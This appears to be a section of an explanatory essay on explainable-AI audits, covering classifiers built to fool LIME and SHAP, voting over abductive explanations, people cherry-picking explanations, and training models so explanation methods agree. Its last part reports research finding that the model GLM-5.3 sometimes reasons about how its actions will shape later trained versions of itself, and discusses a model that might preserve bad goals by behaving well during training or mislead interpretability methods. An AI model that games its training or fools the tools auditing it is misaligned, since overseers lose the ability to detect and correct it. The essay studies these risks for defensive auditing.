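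The main test used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and classifiers that decided most cases by race alone. LIME never ranked race among the top three features for the classifier designed to fool it, while the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel rules ranked race first for 84.5% of defendants and the responsibility rule did so for 92.1%. For the classifier designed to fool SHAP, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of defendants, and each of the three rules did so for at least 86%. Biradar and colleagues report that when race did not score highly, the classifier had used other features to decide the case.

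The responsibility rule's 92.1% overstates how well it singled out race, because features can tie for first place. The rule also ranked one of the unrelated features first for 60.1% of defendants, so race must have tied with that feature for at least 52%. The other two rules ranked the unrelated feature first for only 15.7%.

All three rules exposed the bias, so the choice of rule does not explain the result. LIME and SHAP estimate importance from a limited sample of inputs, while an abductive explanation must hold for every possible input. The voters were all abductive explanations, so the result did not come from different methods outvoting a misled one. A panel of mostly LIME-like methods could have produced a confident wrong answer.

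This protection is hard to extend to large models. Biradar and colleagues note that computing abductive explanations is intractable for most commonly used models. Their rules also need every explanation for each decision, and finding them all is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

### People who choose the explanation

A person can mislead an audit without changing the model. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways for a company to get the explanation it wants. It can switch to another method, change the settings of the same method, or rerun a method that has a random element until a convenient explanation appears. For example, if a method leaves a sensitive feature out of its top five in 10% of runs, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one list without it.

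Each of these explanations may be technically correct, which makes the selection hard to challenge. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank that favours one demographic group tells a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan. This may be true, but it hides that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. Goethals and colleagues discuss companies that want to avoid liability, spread their beliefs or increase their profits. They also describe a company that gives practical advice to applicants it likes and useless advice to those it doesn't.

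Combining methods doesn't remove this freedom and may increase it. Ten methods can form 1,023 panels, and five voting rules bring the total to 5,115 possible analyses, before anyone changes a setting or a weight. Many would give the same ranking, but somebody who wants a particular component to come first has many chances to get that result.

Goethals and colleagues recommend agreed standards for which method to use in which situation, and auditors with no stake in the outcome. Until those exist, they want regulation to require companies to disclose their methods and settings, though they acknowledge this wouldn't prevent all manipulation. Disclosure also doesn't reveal how many runs a company discarded. An auditor could address that by choosing the random seeds or running the analysis independently. These measures limit manipulation by people, but they don't protect against a model that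 gives misleading signals to whoever runs the analysis.

### Training a model so that methods agree

Since conflicting explanations are inconvenient, a developer may want to train a model for which they agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did this with small neural networks on three datasets of six or seven features. Their training minimised

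L = (1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × agreement,

where agreement is a mixture of the correlation between two methods' scores and the correlation between their rankings, and λ sets how much agreement counts. The published formula has a plus sign before the agreement term, which would reward disagreement, so the minus sign must be what they intended.

They trained for agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On held-out California housing data, the two methods ranked 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87%. Agreement also rose between methods that the training had not used, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On a separate electricity-price dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

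Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether training for agreement had made the explanations meaningless by adding random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these in its top five for 11.8% of cases after normal training and 9.1% after training for agreement. On the bank marketing data, SmoothGrad's figure fell from 43.1% to below 1%. In these tests, the methods still usually kept the random features out of the top five after training for agreement, but this doesn't establish that they ranked the useful features correctly.

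The networks also became closer to linear, which may partly explain the agreement, since gradients vary less in a linear model. But linearity can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay, another training technique, made the networks similarly linear with almost no gain in agreement.

The methods did not change, so the higher agreement comes from the new networks. Whether it is evidence that the explanations are correct depends on why the methods agree. Two methods that each order 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, are right about 98.8% of the pairs on which they agree. If something makes them always give the same answer, they agree on every pair but are still right about only 90%. The correct rankings for the trained networks are unknown, so nobody measured where those networks fall between these extremes.

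Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that more agreement between methods does not in itself make a model more interpretable, but they suggest using it as a sanity check, since the choice of method matters less when the methods agree. That is reasonable for a model trained only to predict well, but the check is much weaker if the developer has also trained the model for agreement. Testing methods that were not used in training doesn't fully solve the problem, because the training increased agreement among those methods too. Removing the top-ranked features would be a better test, because it doesn't take agreement as evidence.

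### Strategic reasoning in current models

Everything described so far in this section could happen without the model acting strategically. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research has found reasoning that would be a step towards such a strategy. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its actions will affect later versions of itself. In some transcripts, it reasons that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely after further training. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

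Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. They worry that a model with bad goals could use it to preserve those goals by behaving well during training. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. Their best guess is that update-aware reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, from elaborate reasoning about the tests themselves and how to earn rewards.

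The report does not show a model targeting interpretability tools. The model reasons about how its actions affect training, but to alter a method's ballot, it would have to influence the activations or gradients that the method reads. It would have to do this while still performing its task, and it would need some idea of which changes would mislead the method. A model that reasons about training may have none of these abilities. People can train models to mislead particular detectors, but that does not show that a model would learn to do so without anyone intending it.

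In current audits, the risk that a person selects a convenient explanation is better documented than the risk that a model deliberately alters several ballots. An analyst can still prepare for the second risk by including methods that depend on different signals and reporting how many false ballots would change the result.
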